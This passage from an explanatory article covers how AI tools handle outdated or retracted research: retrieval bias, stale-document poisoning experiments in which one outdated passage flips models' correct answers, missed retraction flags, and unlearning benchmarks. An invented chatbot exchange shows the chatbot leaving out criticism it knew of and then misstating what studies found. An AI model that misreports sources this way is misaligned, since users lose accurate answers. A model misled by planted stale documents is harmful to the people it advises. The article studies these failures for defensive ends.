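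If a tool can't tell the two sides apart, the more numerous side will usually fill the results. Suppose that 20 papers praise a method, 2 criticise it, and all 22 match the query equally well. A tool that returns five of them at random will miss both critics 59% of the time:

(17 × 16) / (22 × 21) ≈ 0.59

The wording of a query can make an outdated answer more likely. According to *Dead Science Walking*, a query built around a hypothesis often resembles the abstracts that support it more than reports of failure, which may use different language. For example, a search on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control wears it down, would give a coherent, positive account if it found only the early papers, although a large 2016 replication across many laboratories found little support for the effect.

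Searching separately for criticism partly solves the problem. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a biomedical system that collects 100 documents when looking for support and 1,000 for contradiction. It uses keywords for both searches, then filters the larger set for phrases such as "no evidence of". A user can imitate this by searching for the finding's name together with "replication", "baseline" or "revisited". In alignment research, "baseline" may work better than a plain negation, because critics often report that a simpler method performed better.

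### Outdated passages can displace a correct answer

Supplying a document can also make an answer worse. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then added one outdated recommendation, labelled with its year. This made 30% of a Llama model's answers wrong and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. In a stress test, a single outdated document made GPT-5.5 answer 74 of 83 medical questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

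The models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so they could use evidence, but they were bad at judging whether it still applied. The documents were only about a line long, and a full paper might give more clues to its age.

Ahmed and colleagues then showed models the same old evidence but dated the question either before or after the guidance changed. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also said when the evidence had stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

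Someone who gives a chatbot an old paper should therefore say what has changed, such as "Later work narrowed this paper's main conclusion in 2025." Adding the newer paper may not be enough. *HoH* (2025) reports that outdated passages substantially lowered accuracy even when the search also returned the relevant current ones.

Tools can rank newer passages higher. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a ranking that took dates into account reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were right, but wrong dates could make it favour outdated evidence. For research findings, even a correct date can mislead, because new surveys sometimes repeat old claims.

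### Whether research assistants flag withdrawn work

AI research assistants with search have a mixed record on retractions, which are the easiest kind of revision to flag. The three that Hammer and colleagues tested never gave a fully correct set of answers. In a June 2025 test described in the AI Incident Database, journalists asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit used 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions.

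*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, by the librarian aarontay, reports better results for one well-publicised retraction, which several tools flagged, including ScholarQA and one mode of Elicit. The publicity may explain the difference, since a web search for a famous case also finds news about it. Tools can also miss a retraction when they rely on a PDF that the user saved beforehand, because that copy contains no notice.

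Since the journalists' test, Consensus has begun using retraction data. Most revised alignment findings have not been retracted by a journal, so this data won't help with them, and the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that a finding still holds.

### An invented exchange, from outdated to checked

This example is invented, but the research in it is real. In December 2026, a policy analyst asks a chatbot with search turned off whether abilities emerge suddenly in large language models. The chatbot repeats the 2022 claim: "Yes. As models grow, they suddenly gain abilities that nobody could have predicted."

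The analyst asks what later work, as of December 2026, has questioned, narrowed or defended the claim. The chatbot replies that researchers proved in 2023 that the jumps were a mirage created by the choice of metric. It evidently had information about the criticism and left it out of its earlier answer, but the new answer overcorrects.

The analyst turns on search and asks for links to the latest dated source and to any replies to the 2023 paper. The chatbot finds the 2024 work on loss thresholds and the 2026 study by Baherwani and colleagues. It writes that the 2026 study "proves that large models gain abilities suddenly".

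The analyst opens the 2026 study and finds that the jumps occurred in small models during training, not between models of different sizes. The 2023 paper's claims are also more cautious than the chatbot's summary.

The analyst writes, "All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the jumps reported in 2022. Others remain with continuous measures, most clearly in small models during training. The newest source I opened was Baherwani and colleagues, 2026. I checked this in December 2026."

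### Newer training data and targeted edits

Developers can train a model on newer text to cover revisions made after its cutoff, but that text may not contain the corrections. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models. The collection contains roughly 12,000 papers that journals retracted before December 2022. Nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction for 115 of the 145 sampled (79%). Developers may therefore have to add corrections deliberately, and more than once, since models learn through repetition.

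Another remedy is to shift the activations at one layer towards the newer answer, which Hossain and colleagues tried on models that had learned both an old and a new name. This worked in 29 to 62% of conflicts, less often than putting a year in the question did for the same model. The edit also has to be limited to conflicts, and when a detector had to find them first, the success rate fell to between 3 and 8%.

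Editing a research finding in a model is probably harder than replacing a name. The edit would usually have to add a condition to the claim, such as "works for steering, but not as well as prompting", and the model would have to apply it however the user phrased the question.

### Unlearning a scientific claim

Unlearning means training a model to lose something it has learned. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, from August 2026, introduced a benchmark called SciUnlearn to test whether this removes a claim or only the model's response to certain wordings. The main test has five steps:

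1. The researchers took computer science papers from Dolma, OLMo's training dataset, so the model had probably seen them.
2. GPT-5 extracted up to five claims from each paper. One was that training a multilingual system on English job titles improves its results in English but worsens them in other languages.
3. They wrote eight questions about each claim in four formats, including multiple choice and true or false. After discarding questions that failed a check with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they divided the rest into two differently worded sets about the same 170 claims.
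4. They trained the model to forget the answers in one set while preserving its answers about other material.
5. They tested it on both sets. If the claim itself had gone, both scores should have fallen.

One of the training methods, gradient difference, updates the model's parameters θ like this:

θ′ = θ + η w_f ∇L_forget − η w_r ∇L_retain

L_forget is the loss on the answers to be forgotten, and L_retain is the loss on the answers to be kept. ∇L is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, η is the step size, and w_f and w_r set the balance between forgetting and retaining. Each update makes the answers to be forgotten less likely and the answers to be kept more likely.

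The table shows exact-match accuracy before and after unlearning. The first two runs used gradient difference. The third used a different method on claims from retracted papers.

| Run | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, unlearning with set 1 | 94% → 58% | 89% → 88% | 59% → 56% |
| OLMo, unlearning with set 2 | 89% → 84% | 94% → 78% | 59% → 58% |
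| Llama, retracted papers, set 1 | 85% → 33% | 76% → 13% | 65% → 51% |

In the first run, the model stopped correctly answering the questions it was trained on, but it could still answer questions about the same points when they were worded differently, so training had suppressed the wording rather than the claim. Training did more damage to other content from the same papers, where accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

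The second run doesn't fit this explanation, because the untrained questions lost more accuracy than the trained ones. Set 1 may be easier to disrupt, and the two runs also used different training settings. The researchers conclude that forgetting mostly stays within the trained set, which matches most of their gradient-difference results but not the second run.

In the Llama run, forgetting did spread, but general knowledge fell by 14 points. The 13% score is also suspiciously low, because random guessing would get half of the true-or-false questions and a quarter of the multiple-choice ones right. The model had probably learned to avoid the right answers, or had stopped answering in the required form.

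### Keeping the history

Even perfect unlearning would be the wrong aim for most revised findings. Someone who asks about inverse scaling needs to know both what the contest found in 2022 and 2023 and what happened in larger models. A model without the original result could not explain the revision or recognise the old claim in a new survey. The original measurements are often still correct, so unlearning them would remove true information.

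The case for making a model forget is stronger for dangerous knowledge, which the SciUnlearn researchers also have in mind, than for fabricated results, because a model that knows a result is fake can warn people about it. *Dead Science Walking* likewise proposes a score that doesn't penalise a system for merely mentioning retracted papers.

It would be better to train models on text that explicitly connects what the original paper claimed with what later work changed, and when. Davidson and colleagues' models kept accepting an old answer after training that did not identify it as wrong. Ahmed and colleagues' large models did much better if the prompt specified when the old evidence had stopped applying. Both results suggest making the connection explicit, although neither study tested this kind of training on research findings. The text would also have to specify which part of the original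 claim had failed, because a model that learned only that the claim was wrong would over-correct.
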